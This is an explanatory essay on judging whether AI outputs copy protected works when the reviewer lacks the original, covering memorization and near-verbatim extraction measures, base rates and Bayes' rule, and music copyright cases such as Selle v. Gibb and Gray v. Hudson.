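# Judging whether an AI model reproduced a protected work when the reviewer does not have the original

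## What an overseer has to decide, and why the original matters

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images and recordings, and copyright protects much of that material. Most of what a model produces appears in no earlier work, but some outputs repeat an existing text or piece of music exactly or with only trivial changes. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the training of models, but a growing number concern their outputs.

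The overseer is the person or team who judges whether a model's output reproduces a protected work, and may be an auditor, an editor, a judge or a juror. The reference is the protected work itself, held for comparison with the output. Without the reference, an overseer can't read the two texts side by side and has only the output and perhaps a suspicion that it was copied.

In January 2026 the New York Times ran a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by Alex Preston, a freelance critic. The review described Italy as "a country of contradictions: battered, divided, misguided and miraculous", where circuses rise on wasteland. Nothing in that sentence points to another author. Preston had used an AI tool on his draft and did not notice that it had added someone else's words. In August 2025, Christobel Kent had reviewed the same novel in the Guardian and written of "a country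 of contradictions, battered, war-torn, divided, misguided and miraculous", where circuses spring up on wasteland. Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI* prints both versions, along with a smaller overlap in which Kent's phrase "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" appears in Preston's review with a comma added. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026), a reader alerted the paper almost three months after publication.

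Anyone who has both sentences in front of them can judge the case in a minute, but nobody at the Times had both until the reader wrote in.

### Match, copying, protection

An overseer has to decide whether a sentence like Preston's matches an existing work, whether the match resulted from copying, and whether copyright protects the part that the model copied. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

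A reviewer can be certain that an AI tool copied a text without knowing whether it found the text online or stored it during training. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* says Preston's tool went online and took the passages from the Guardian's page. This is a weak inference from how close the wording is, since a model that had stored Kent's review during training could have produced the same wording. In its own note, the Times says only that the tool incorporated Guardian material. The difference hardly matters to an editor, but it determines the answer for an auditor who wants to know what a model retains from its training data.

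Copyright lawyers separated these questions long before generative AI. *"Nonconventional" Musical Analysis and "Disguised" Infringement* (Avsec, 2004) explains that a plaintiff must prove a valid copyright, then that the defendant actually copied, then that the copying took enough to be unlawful. If the defendant did not copy, similarity is irrelevant, even if the two works are identical. Two programmers who independently write the same software can each hold a copyright in it.

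Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so they rely on circumstantial evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike. Courts used "substantial similarity" both for likeness that helps to prove copying and for likeness great enough to infringe. In 1990 the law professor Alan Latman proposed calling the first kind "probative similarity". "Substantial similarity" then means only likeness in protected expression great enough to infringe. IP Update's *Substantial Similarity* explains that any resemblance may count as evidence of copying, whether or not copyright protects the elements that resemble each other. A shared misprint, for example, is excellent evidence of copying even though copyright does not protect misprints.

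Not every court has adopted Latman's term. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press* (2025), a dispute over two liturgical songs, a plaintiff can still prove copying by showing access and "substantial" similarity, or "striking" similarity alone. Less than two weeks later, another Ninth Circuit panel conceded that some of the court's cases had confused factual copying with unlawful appropriation, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Ponders Striking Similarity or Penny Dreadful Coincidence* reports. Anyone who borrows a standard from a judgment should check which of the two the judges meant.

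### What it means for a model to have memorized a text

For AI models, questions about copying are usually questions about memorization. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines the term for lawyers: a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Memorization is thus a property of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model regurgitates when its output contains memorized training data, whether or not anyone sought it. Extraction is getting a model to output memorized data, usually by deliberate prompting. A model must have memorized a text to regurgitate it, but it can also memorize a text that no ordinary prompt brings out.

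The image generator Stable Diffusion memorized a photograph from its training set. When researchers gave it the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainier, slightly shifted copy. A user of another generator, DALL·E 3, asked for Darth Vader getting into a bike accident in Telford. The character is unmistakable in the result, but no training image shows that scene, so Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count the image as memorization. It may still raise a copyright problem.

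In one text example, a passage from OpenAI's GPT-4 is printed beside the New York Times article on taxi medallions that it reproduces. The model wrote "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "its signature yellow cabs", and it left out a sentence about the more than $855 million that the city had made from the taxi trade. The match is near-verbatim, meaning that the order and wording are the same except for small changes, whereas a verbatim match has no changes.

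How small is small? Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, answer with a distance and a tolerance. One of their distances, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into the other. If $y$ is the output, $r$ the reference and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, the output is a near-verbatim match when

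$$d(y, r) \le \varepsilon.$$

Setting the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0 counts only verbatim copies, and a different tolerance can change what an audit finds. In one example, Meta's Llama 1 13B is given a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and produces the exact continuation with probability 0.1431, about one time in seven. Its most probable continuation differs slightly from the original, so a check for an exact match in that continuation alone would find nothing. Counting two near-verbatim variants along with the exact text raises the probability to 0.3579. The share of Wikipedia passages that can be extracted from the open model OLMo 2 32B likewise rises from 1.42% to 2.57% when near-verbatim matches count. All of these calculations compare the model's output with the original text $r$, so an overseer who does not have $r$ cannot do them.

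An exact match with training data does not always come from memorization, because some sentences are predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The later passages served as negative controls, texts the model should not have seen, so matches on them show how often the test wrongly indicates memorization. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, about a quarter as often. When the match had to run for 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure rests on a single control that turned out to have been in the training data. A 10-token match is therefore poor evidence of memorization,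 and a 50-token match is much better evidence. Studies that extracted whole books used far longer matches.

### Why a technical finding does not settle the legal question

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement, so even an audit that proved a passage came from memorized training data would not by itself establish infringement. Their analysis deals mainly with United States law.

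Memorization alone does not establish infringement, for fairly uncontroversial reasons. Models memorize phone numbers, stock phrases and other material that copyright does not cover. Cooper and Grimmelmann, who disagree with Haviv and colleagues on much else, add an alphabetical list of the fifty states, a novel in the public domain, and text that the developer has licensed or that a court would allow as fair use. The length of the text does not help much either. One court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another refused protection to a longer phrase from a deodorant advertisement.

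Memorization is not necessary for infringement, because some works have what lawyers call thick protection, while others have only thin protection. A work that consists mostly of facts or conventional elements has thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. Haviv and colleagues give the example of a news article, whose facts others may restate in their own words. A novel with developed characters and a plot has thick protection, and a text can infringe it without repeating any of its sentences. On this view, an overseer who searches only for matching strings will flag some harmless outputs and pass some infringing ones.

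An October 2025 ruling illustrates the distinction. Judge Sidney Stein declined to dismiss authors' claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes him as saying that an observer could find a summary of George R.R. Martin's *Game of Thrones* substantially similar because of its "plot, characters, and themes". OpenAI had compared the summaries to summaries of news articles, which the same judge had earlier found not substantially similar to the originals, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes. The ruling decides only that a jury could side with the authors, not that the summaries infringe.

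There is sharper disagreement about whether the model itself is a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under the Copyright Act, because someone can get the work back out. Haviv and colleagues reply that extraction experiments rely on prior knowledge, since researchers prompt with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain *The Great Gatsby*, whereas a PDF reader needs no such help to open a file. Haviv and colleagues compare the model to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds, which contains all the information but arguably is not a copy. The comparison seems strained for a text that comes out one time in seven, and stronger for one that needs long and exact prompting. Courts have also split. Lemley and Cooper report that a Munich court found a copy of song lyrics in ChatGPT, while a London court held that Stable Diffusion was not an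 infringing copy of the photo agency Getty's images.

An overseer who judges outputs can leave that dispute open, since both camps accept that an output itself can be an infringing copy. More useful are the four questions that Haviv and colleagues would put to any output:

- Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
- Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
- Does it persist across different prompts?
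- Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

Nobody can answer the first two questions without the original. Repeated prompting can show that a model keeps producing a passage, but it will also keep producing a cliché. Answering the last question requires a control like the one in the Wikipedia experiment.

### Who holds the reference

Who has the original determines what an overseer can establish. The overseer's position is easiest when they have it themselves, as the judges did in *GEMA v. Suno*, a German case about AI-generated songs. All three questions can then be argued from the evidence, though experts may still disagree.

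An overseer may instead have a large but incomplete index, such as a catalogue of recordings or a copy of part of the web. If a search finds a match, the overseer can compare the output with it as before. Finding no match does not establish that the output is original, because the protected work may be missing from the index or present in a form that the search did not match. An overseer can easily record "no match found" as "original" by mistake.

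Often someone else holds the original. The developer has, or once had, the training data. The rights holder has the work and knows it well, so the Times could compare its own articles with GPT-4's output. The overseer depends on what they will search for and disclose, and both have an interest in the answer. Outside researchers regularly face the same problem, and Cooper and Grimmelmann note that those who study commercial models often do not know the training data and must use proxies for it.

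The judgment is hardest when nobody involved knows which work to look for. The Times's editors were in this position without realising it, until a reader happened to identify the work. Auditors cannot count on such a reader, particularly for outputs that never appear in public.

### How often a flag is right

Overseers can wrongly declare an output copied (a false positive) or pass a copied output as original (a false negative). Test designers usually quote the rates of both errors. An overseer cannot judge how much to trust a flag from those rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate, which is the share of copied outputs among all outputs examined.

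Take 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are copies. A test flags 99% of copies and 1% of everything else, which sounds excellent.

| | Copied | Not copied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The test misses only one copy, but just 99 of its 1,098 flags, about 9%, are correct. An overseer who treated every flag as proof would make 999 wrong accusations.

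Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to carry from case to case. Write $C$ for "the output is a copy" and $M$ for the observed match or flag. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(\text{not } C \mid M)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the work was copied than if it was not. In the example it is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The odds before the test are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999, so the odds after a flag are 99 to 999. If 10,000 of the outputs were copies instead of 100, about 92% of the test's flags would be correct. At the original base rate, making 95% of flags correct would require a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. Requiring a second test with the same error rates to flag the output too would raise the share of correct flags to about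 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two tests that both react to stock phrases will tend to wrongly flag the same outputs.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues present a test that lets an auditor fix the false-positive rate in advance, but they warn that this guarantee applies to each candidate individually. It does not by itself limit the share of wrong flags when an auditor tests many candidates together. In their Wikipedia figures, an exact match of 10 tokens multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by roughly four (7.54 / 1.84), which would raise odds of 1 to 999 to only about 4 to 999.

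Probative similarity can be read as a likelihood ratio expressed in words. Latman's test was whether the likeness "justifies an inference of copying", and it does when the likeness would be improbable without copying. Evidence of access raises the prior odds of copying. Striking similarity can support the inference without such evidence, because coincidence is then so improbable that copying is likely even if the prior odds were low. The probability of copying does not determine whether the copied part is protected.

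All of this assumes, though, that the overseer can observe $M$, a match with a particular work. Without the reference, the overseer has only the output and can look only for signs such as unusually polished prose or a change in style halfway down the page. Plenty of original writing has those features too, so their likelihood ratio is probably not far above one. At a low base rate, an overseer who relied on them would be wrong about nearly every output they flagged.

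## Two music verdicts that judges set aside: Selle v. Gibb and Gray v. Hudson

Even a reviewer who has the original can misread what a match shows. In two American lawsuits over pop songs, jurors listened to both songs, heard an expert list their similarities, and found for the plaintiffs. Judges set aside both verdicts because they found too little evidence of copying in *Selle v. Gibb* and held in *Gray v. Hudson* that copyright did not protect what the two songs shared.

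### Selle v. Gibb: twenty-four matching notes

Ronald Selle, an Illinois antique dealer who played in a small band, wrote "Let It End" in one day in the autumn of 1975. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" on a neighbour's cassette player and thought it was his own tune. He sued the Bee Gees, the brothers Barry, Robin and Maurice Gibb, and in 1983 a federal jury in Chicago found for him.

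Selle's case rested on Arrand Parsons, a professor of music at Northwestern University. The appeals court's opinion in *Selle v. Gibb* (Cudahy, 1984) includes his note counts. In the first eight bars, 24 notes had the same pitch and position in both songs, out of 34 in Selle's and 40 in the Bee Gees'. Thirty rhythmic impulses also matched, out of 35 in Selle's and 40 in the Bee Gees'. In the last four bars, 14 notes matched in pitch, and 11 of 14 rhythmic impulses matched. Parsons testified that the songs "could not have been written independent of one another", and that he knew of no two songs by different composers with as many striking similarities.

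The jurors had printed cards with plastic overlays on which red arrows joined the matching notes. The cross-examination, which Reynolds reconstructs from the trial record in *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*, brought out facts that the cards omitted. Parsons had never before compared two popular songs. The Bee Gees' lawyer named eighteen of their albums, and Parsons had listened to none of them. He did not know whether popular songs generally resemble one another a great deal. When asked why he had not checked whether other songs used the same rhythm, he replied that his assignment was to compare these two songs.

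Those answers gave only half of the likelihood ratio. Parsons had shown a close match, as one would expect if the Bee Gees had copied, but he had no figure for how often unrelated pop songs match as closely. Sharing 24 notes is remarkable if two ballads typically share five in their opening bars, but not if they typically share 20. As a negative control, he could have made the same count on pairs of songs whose composers could not have heard each other's work.

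The trial record contained something like a control, a tape the defence had prepared that mixed excerpts from both songs with other music, including the Beatles' "From Me to You", Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and two earlier songs by Barry Gibb. Selle's side put the tape into evidence but never asked Parsons about it. Judge Cudahy heard "at least superficial similarities" among the excerpts, and Selle had admitted some likeness between his melody and several of the others. A few excerpts picked by the defence can't establish how common such a match is, but they were more evidence on that question than Parsons offered.

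Selle nonetheless had a serious case. The two matching passages were musically unrelated, and each appeared in the same place in both songs. A single coincidence, or a single older tune that both songs drew on, would therefore explain only one of the matches. If one unrelated song in a thousand matched each passage by chance, and the two chances were independent, only one in a million would match both, but nobody had measured these rates. Selle's lawyers also played Maurice Gibb an excerpt from "Let It End", which he identified as "How Deep Is Your Love". The press made much of this mistake. Cronin, in a comment on the case, points out that Gibb had heard only the musical skeleton of Selle's song, not either group's performance. The mistake confirmed that the melodies were alike, but Gibb could have made it whether or not anyone had copied.

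The defence called no expert, so Parsons was the only expert the jurors heard. According to Reynolds, the defence lawyer sensed that the judge found Parsons's testimony inadequate, and calling a defence expert would have allowed Selle to call another witness who might have made up for its weaknesses.

### Why the verdict fell

After the trial, Judge George Leighton overrode the jury, chiefly because Selle had not shown that the Bee Gees had access to his song, meaning a reasonable opportunity to hear it. Selle had sent a tape and sheet music to eleven companies. Eight returned the material, three never replied, and no evidence connected any of them to the Bee Gees. His band had played the song two or three times around Chicago, but no evidence showed that the Bee Gees or their associates were there.

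Cudahy compares Selle's song, which had reached almost nobody, with the works in earlier cases. George Harrison lost a suit over "My Sweet Lord" on the theory that he had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine". That song had been America's biggest hit for five weeks. In another case, sales of 200,000 records and several national broadcasts supported an inference of access, but in a third, almost 10,000 copies and national broadcasts did not.

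The Bee Gees had witnesses to a writing session near Paris in January 1977 and a work tape of the song being developed. The tape was limited evidence that they had not copied, because it does not seem to capture the very beginning of the writing, and a songwriter can develop a remembered tune on tape as easily as a new one. But Selle offered nothing to contradict the witnesses.

Selle argued on appeal that striking similarity can prove access by itself. Cudahy defined striking similarity as similarity that can reasonably be explained only by copying, and not by coincidence, independent creation or a common source. Cudahy gave more weight to an unexpected break in the metre, an apparent error shared by both works, or an unusually intricate passage than to the number of identical notes, which is not decisive. Some differences can also suggest copying, such as clumsy substitutions that look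 like an attempt to hide it.

Parsons's testimony did not meet this definition, even if it was all correct. He said that the songs could not have arisen independently, but two songs can be related because both borrow from a third. In his deposition, he was asked whether copying was the only way the Bee Gees could have arrived at the closing theme. He said he wouldn't know, and he stood by that answer at trial. Selle's lawyer argued that the defence should have to prove a common source. Cudahy put the burden on Selle, since ruling out a common source is part of what "striking" means, and noted that the source might have been an earlier Bee Gees song. An overseer judging a language model's output can also fail to rule out a common source. A sentence that matches a novel may have reached the model through another book that quotes the novel, or both books may quote something older.

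Cudahy also thought it appropriate to demand more similarity where a plaintiff has less evidence of access. Bayes' rule requires this when the question is whether copying occurred. If the evidence of access makes the prior odds of copying 1 to 10, a likelihood ratio of 190 brings the probability to 95%. If the prior odds are one to a million, reaching 95% takes a ratio of 19 million. And if a composer kept a song locked away, no amount of similarity could show that a stranger copied it. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected a different version of the idea, in which strong evidence of access lowered the amount of substantial similarity a plaintiff had to prove. That also makes sense, because proof that someone heard a song does not make a borrowed part of it any more protected. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to access is the presence of the work in the training data.

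The appeals court upheld Leighton's ruling in July 1984. It found that Selle had not proved that the Bee Gees copied the melody, but it did not find that they had written it independently.

### Gray v. Hudson: six notes in common

Access was a much smaller obstacle for Marcus Gray, a Christian hip-hop artist who performs as Flame. He and two collaborators sued Katheryn Hudson, known as Katy Perry, and her co-writers over an ostinato, a short instrumental figure that repeats through a song. Gray's "Joyful Noise" came out in 2008, received millions of views on YouTube and MySpace, and appeared on a Grammy-nominated album. Perry's "Dark Horse" came out in 2013.

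In the Ninth Circuit's 2022 opinion in *Gray v. Hudson*, Smith writes both figures in scale degrees, which number the notes of a scale upwards from its home note, 1. This lets readers compare melodies in different keys.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Horse" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| "Joyful Noise", first half | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
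| "Joyful Noise", second half | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Six of the eight positions match (75%), a higher share than in the opening bars of the Selle case. Both musical figures use the minor scale, and all their notes are the same length.

Gray's expert, the musicologist Todd Decker, listed five or six points of similarity: the length of the figure, its rhythm, its scale degrees, the shape of the melody, the timbre (the colour of the sound) and the way the figure stands out in a sparse mix. He based his conclusion on the combination and said no single point would have been enough. Lawrence Ferrara, for the defence, pointed to the endings, where "Dark Horse" leaps from scale degree 1 to 5 while "Joyful Noise" steps from 2 to 1. He also searched for prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the same element, and found the same sequence of six pitches in "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas"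 and nearly the same one in "Merrily We Roll Along", which shares its tune with "Mary Had a Little Lamb". Three more pieces that predate "Joyful Noise", including one by Perry's co-writer Dr. Luke, descend from 3 to 2 to 1 in an even rhythm.

In 2019 the jury found that the defendants had a reasonable opportunity to hear "Joyful Noise" and used protected material from it. The jurors awarded Gray's side about $2.8 million, based on 22.5% of the net profits from "Dark Horse". The trial judge, Christina Snyder, set the verdict aside in March 2020, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision two years later.

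### Filtering out what everyone uses

Both courts asked what similarity remained after removing everything that copyright does not protect. Neither decided that Perry's team had composed the figure without hearing Gray's. Snyder rejected every challenge to the verdict except the argument about similarity, and the appeals court did not consider access.

Judge Smith goes through Decker's points in turn. The minor scale is free for anyone to use. Eight notes in an even rhythm are a trite choice, and Decker had said that no composer is entitled to monopolize that rhythm. The sparse texture is too abstract to protect. Timbre is part of a performance or recording, and Gray had sued only over the composition. The melodic shape follows ordinary conventions of tension and release, in which the third note of the scale tends towards the second, and the second towards the home note.

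Smith distinguishes a melody, which needs rhythm, from a bare series of pitches. An eight-note melody may be protected, but its pitch sequence alone is not. The US Copyright Office's guidance uses an eight-note sequence as an example of something too short to register.

The prior art helped to show that Gray had no claim to the sequence, and it also made coincidence more plausible. Smith quotes an earlier decision in which similar phrases in older works showed that "the probability of independent, coincidental production was great". The Selle jury never received this information. But five examples of prior art show only that other composers had arrived at similar figures, not how often they did.

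A larger search took place after the trial. RISM (2020), which maintains a database of historical music sources, reports that fifteen musicologists drew partly on it for a brief they filed in support of Perry in January 2020. Gray's side objected that the trial judge should not have relied on evidence from outside the trial. Smith replied that removing the trial judge's one citation of it would have changed nothing. Litigants still dispute the method. In the *Sound and Color v Sam Smith joint brief* (2026), filed that July, the plaintiff argues that the defence experts' way of using prior art is "not legitimate" and asks the court to exclude their opinions. Prior art also mattered in the Munich case over AI-generated songs.

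Gray's best argument was that a combination of common elements can be protected even if none of its parts is, and the law supports him on that point. The required level of creativity is very low, and the Ninth Circuit had earlier refused to treat seven notes as too few to protect. Decker had testified that a completely even rhythm is uncommon in popular music, and the two children's songs used the major scale and had neither the synthesizer nor the sparse mix. The jurors had heard both experts and weighed all this. The law firm Lowe Law stresses that nobody disputed the jury instructions.

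Smith answers that the arrangement must itself be original. An alphabetical phone book's arrangement is not, and in an earlier case neither was that of a lifelike glass jellyfish inside clear glass. "Joyful Noise" and "Dark Horse" mainly share the notes 3-3-3-3-2-2 in an even rhythm, which Smith describes as a two-note piece of a descending minor scale with some notes repeated. Protecting it would come close to giving Gray a monopoly over two-note sequences. Snyder had added that even if the combination deserved protection, that protection would be thin, and the two figures were not virtually identical.

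This is a convincing answer about protection, but Decker's argument is stronger as evidence of copying. Suppose that each of five shared features occurs in one song in ten. If the features were independent, only one song in 100,000 would have all five. They are probably not independent, because a producer who chooses a high synthesizer line for a sparse hip-hop track is likely to want it short and repetitive. Even so, a combination can be rarer than any of its parts, so an overseer checking whether a model memorized a passage should weigh unprotected features too.

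### How often chance would produce the same notes

Smith mentions the "limited number of expressive choices" in an eight-note figure. With seven scale degrees available at each of eight positions, there are

$$7^8 = 5{,}764{,}801$$

possible patterns. If 100 million tracks each contained one such figure, and every note were drawn at random, each pattern would turn up in about 17 tracks on average. The six notes that "Joyful Noise" and "Dark Horse" share have only $7^6 = 117{,}649$ possibilities, so about 850 tracks would begin with them. A songwriter who found one of those tracks and nothing else would have no reason to think it was the source.

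Composers do not draw notes at random, and this makes coincidences more common. If pattern $i$ has probability $p_i$, two independently written figures agree with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2 \ge \frac{1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of patterns. The two sides are equal only when every pattern is equally likely. Any preference for some patterns over others raises the chance of a match.

A crude model shows how large the effect can be. The first note can be any of the seven scale degrees, and each later note repeats the one before it or moves one step up or down, so there are $7 \times 3^{L-1}$ possible figures of length $L$. The table compares this model with random notes, again for 100 million tracks with one figure each.

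| Notes in figure | Patterns, any notes | Tracks per pattern | Patterns, repeats and steps only | Tracks per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 117,649 | 850 | 1,701 | 58,789 |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | 17 | 15,309 | 6,532 |
| 12 | 13,841,287,201 | 0.007 | 1,240,029 | 81 |

Real melodies also leap, as "Dark Horse" does at the end of its figure, so the stepwise columns overstate how many tracks would share the same pitches. If each of eight random notes could be either long or short, each pitch pattern would have 256 possible rhythms, and the average number of tracks matching in both pitch and rhythm would fall from 17 to about 0.07. The table therefore can't give the probability that Perry's team arrived at the figure by chance, but it does show that six or eight matching pitches, with nothing unusual about them, are weak evidence of copying.

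Evidence suggests that real melodies tend to be similar. *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie* (Frieler and Müllensiefen, 2020) summarizes a study of pop songs whose melodies consisted entirely of short snippets that also occur in many other songs, especially when the comparison ignored rhythm. *The Rarity of Musical Audio Signals Within the Space of Possible Audio Generation* (2024) cites an experiment in which amateurs wrote pop melodies to a given chord sequence, and some of the melodies overlapped.

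This arithmetic makes Selle's 24 matching notes look far stronger, with $7^{24}$, or about 190 billion billion, possibilities, but it overstates the evidence because the notes were not 24 separate choices. Both of his themes take a short motive and repeat it higher or lower, and the Bee Gees' lawyer pressed him on how mechanical that repetition is. If a six-note motive appears four times, someone who matches the motive and the starting notes of its three repetitions will match all 24 notes, so the number of possibilities is only $7^9$, or about 40 million. An overseer who counts matching words in a refrain, a list or a legal formula can overstate the evidence in the same way.

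### All the Music

Damien Riehl, a copyright lawyer and musician, and Noah Rubin, a programmer and musician, wrote software that generated every 12-note melody on the eight pitches of one octave, counting the top and bottom notes separately. That makes $8^{12} = 68{,}719{,}476{,}736$ melodies. Input's *Algorithm found every possible pop melody* reports a speed of 300,000 melodies a second, at which the run would take under three days. Riehl and Rubin saved the melodies as MIDI files, a standard digital format for notes, and gave up any rights in them. They later added longer scales, and the title of All the Music's *471 billion melodies* gives the size of the catalogue.

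Riehl and Rubin want to protect songwriters from accusations of unconscious copying, which are nearly impossible to disprove when almost everyone can hear almost any song. All the Music's *FAQs* argue that if computer-generated melodies can be copyrighted, the pair have released theirs to the public, and that if they can't, because melodies are only mathematical facts, nobody else can own the same melodies either.

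The project shows that short melodies are finite in number and that a computer can list them all, but its legal conclusion is much weaker. Huber agrees in *Falling Flat* that machine-generated melodies have no copyright but denies that melodies are mere facts. American copyright also requires independent creation and a little creativity, not novelty, so a songwriter who has never opened the catalogue can own a melody that is in it.

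The catalogue is even less useful for judging whether a particular person copied. Ferrara's examples were useful because people had composed them. The catalogue lists every melody within its limits once, including both the opening of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and tunes that nobody would sing, so it contains no information about how often people write any of them. A melody within those limits will have a match there whether or not someone copied it, so the likelihood ratio of a match is exactly 1.

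Some of the project's counts also make coincidence look more likely than it was. The *FAQs* describe the melody at issue in the "My Sweet Lord" case as five notes drawn from three pitches, which allows only $3^5 = 243$ possibilities. That figure counts only the sequences possible once the three pitches are chosen, and it leaves out the music around the motif. By contrast, Cudahy quotes the court that ruled against Harrison as finding a "highly unique pattern".

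Estimating how easily a tune arises by chance requires a large collection of melodies that people wrote. Frieler and Müllensiefen propose measuring a melody's individuality by the average information content of its parts, calculated from such a collection. In the usual definition, a part with relative frequency $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a part found in one melody out of eight carries 3 bits and a part found in one out of 1,024 carries 10. They caution that the psychological basis for such methods still needs robust studies.

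An overseer could run this calculation on a generated melody, or a similar one on a sentence, without knowing which work it might come from. A low score would be a reason not to accuse anyone based on that passage alone. A high score would mean that any match deserved serious attention, but it would not show copying, because new melodies and sentences also score high.

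## How reliable musicologists, lay listeners and similarity algorithms are

In the Selle and Gray cases, jurors heard experts explain what the songs had in common. Legal scholars dispute how much such experts can know, and researchers have tested how closely listeners and algorithms agree with courts.

### What a forensic musicologist does

Forensic musicologists analyse music for legal disputes. In 2023, Andy Stone and Troy Powers sued over Mariah Carey's 1994 hit "All I Want for Christmas Is You", having released a song of the same title in 1989. Lawrence Ferrara, who had earlier testified for Katy Perry's side, testified for Carey and her co-writer Walter Afanasieff. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes his method in detail.

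He worked from recordings of both songs and sheet music for Carey's. He transcribed passages from each. Carey's song is in G and Stone's begins in A, so he moved both transcriptions into C major, which gives chords and notes that play the same role the same name. He then charted the sections of each song and compared them element by element.

| Element | Stone and Powers, 1989 | Carey and Afanasieff, 1994 |
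|---|---|---|
| Structure | No chorus, two bridges, a solo | Three choruses, one bridge, no solo |
| Harmony, first verse | Leaves the C chord after one beat | Stays on the C chord for four bars |
| Metre and main tempo | 12/8, 72 beats a minute | 4/4, 150 beats a minute |
| Place of the title line | End of the verse | End of the chorus |

In the melody of the title line, he found no corresponding notes with the same pitch or duration.

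Ferrara then searched for prior art in the lyrics of 38 earlier Christmas songs. He found the idea behind the title line in at least 19 of them, several with the same or nearly the same words. He did not search for earlier melodies or harmonies, because he had found no musical similarity between the two songs that called for it. Finally, he judged the similarities in the context of the two complete songs and concluded that they shared only a common lyrical idea and some Christmas clichés.

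### Deciding which notes count

All of these comparisons depend on the transcription. Pop singers add slides and extra notes, and a musicologist who wants the underlying composition has to decide which to leave out. Robert Walser, who chaired the musicology department at UCLA, did this in *Swirsky v. Carey*, an earlier lawsuit over a different Carey song, "Thank God I Found You". He omitted notes he considered ornamental and wrote down only the basic pitches and rhythms of the bass lines. Rosenberg (2006) objects in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that musicologists have no agreed rule for this, so one expert can make two songs look more alike than another expert would.

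Leaving out ornaments can also hide copying. The earliest recording of George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" contained a small ornamental note that also occurs in "He's So Fine". That note helped persuade a court that Harrison had copied, according to *Forensic Musicology*, a paper by Begault, Heise and Peltier (2014) for the Audio Engineering Society. Harrison later dropped the note, and the sheet music does not have it. An expert who worked from the sheet music alone, or removed every ornament, would have missed this evidence, which is much like a shared misprint.

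Some experts change the notes before comparing two melodies. In *Johnson v. Gordon*, the plaintiff's expert turned one melody upside down and backwards, altered its rhythm and added a note. Even then, the third notes of the two melodies did not match. An expert who tries a melody forwards, backwards, upside down and both at once has up to four chances to find a coincidence. If the report shows only the best result, the reader won't know about the other attempts.

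Begault and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write down their points of comparison, and what will count as a match at each point, before the analysis. A second expert should be able to repeat the work and get a similar result. Writing the criteria down first would stop an expert from choosing which notes matter after seeing which choice helps the client, though it would not settle which notes do matter.

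### May an expert say that someone copied?

Begault and colleagues, who work in forensic musicology, complain that the field has no stated method for reaching an objective conclusion. They call it pseudo-scientific for an expert to rely on a "golden ear", a supposed special talent for hearing similarity. They also quote the US National Research Council's finding that few forensic sciences have adequate measures of how accurate their inferences are. They expect that it may be a long time before musicology has error rates, because every case differs.

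The law professor Alfred Yen (2024), in *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation*, concludes that courts misuse musicologists' testimony in ways that confuse juries. He would still let musicologists point out formal similarities and help jurors understand whether those similarities suggest copying, because their training equips them to do so. But he considers their opinions on whether the defendant copied too unreliable to admit under the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

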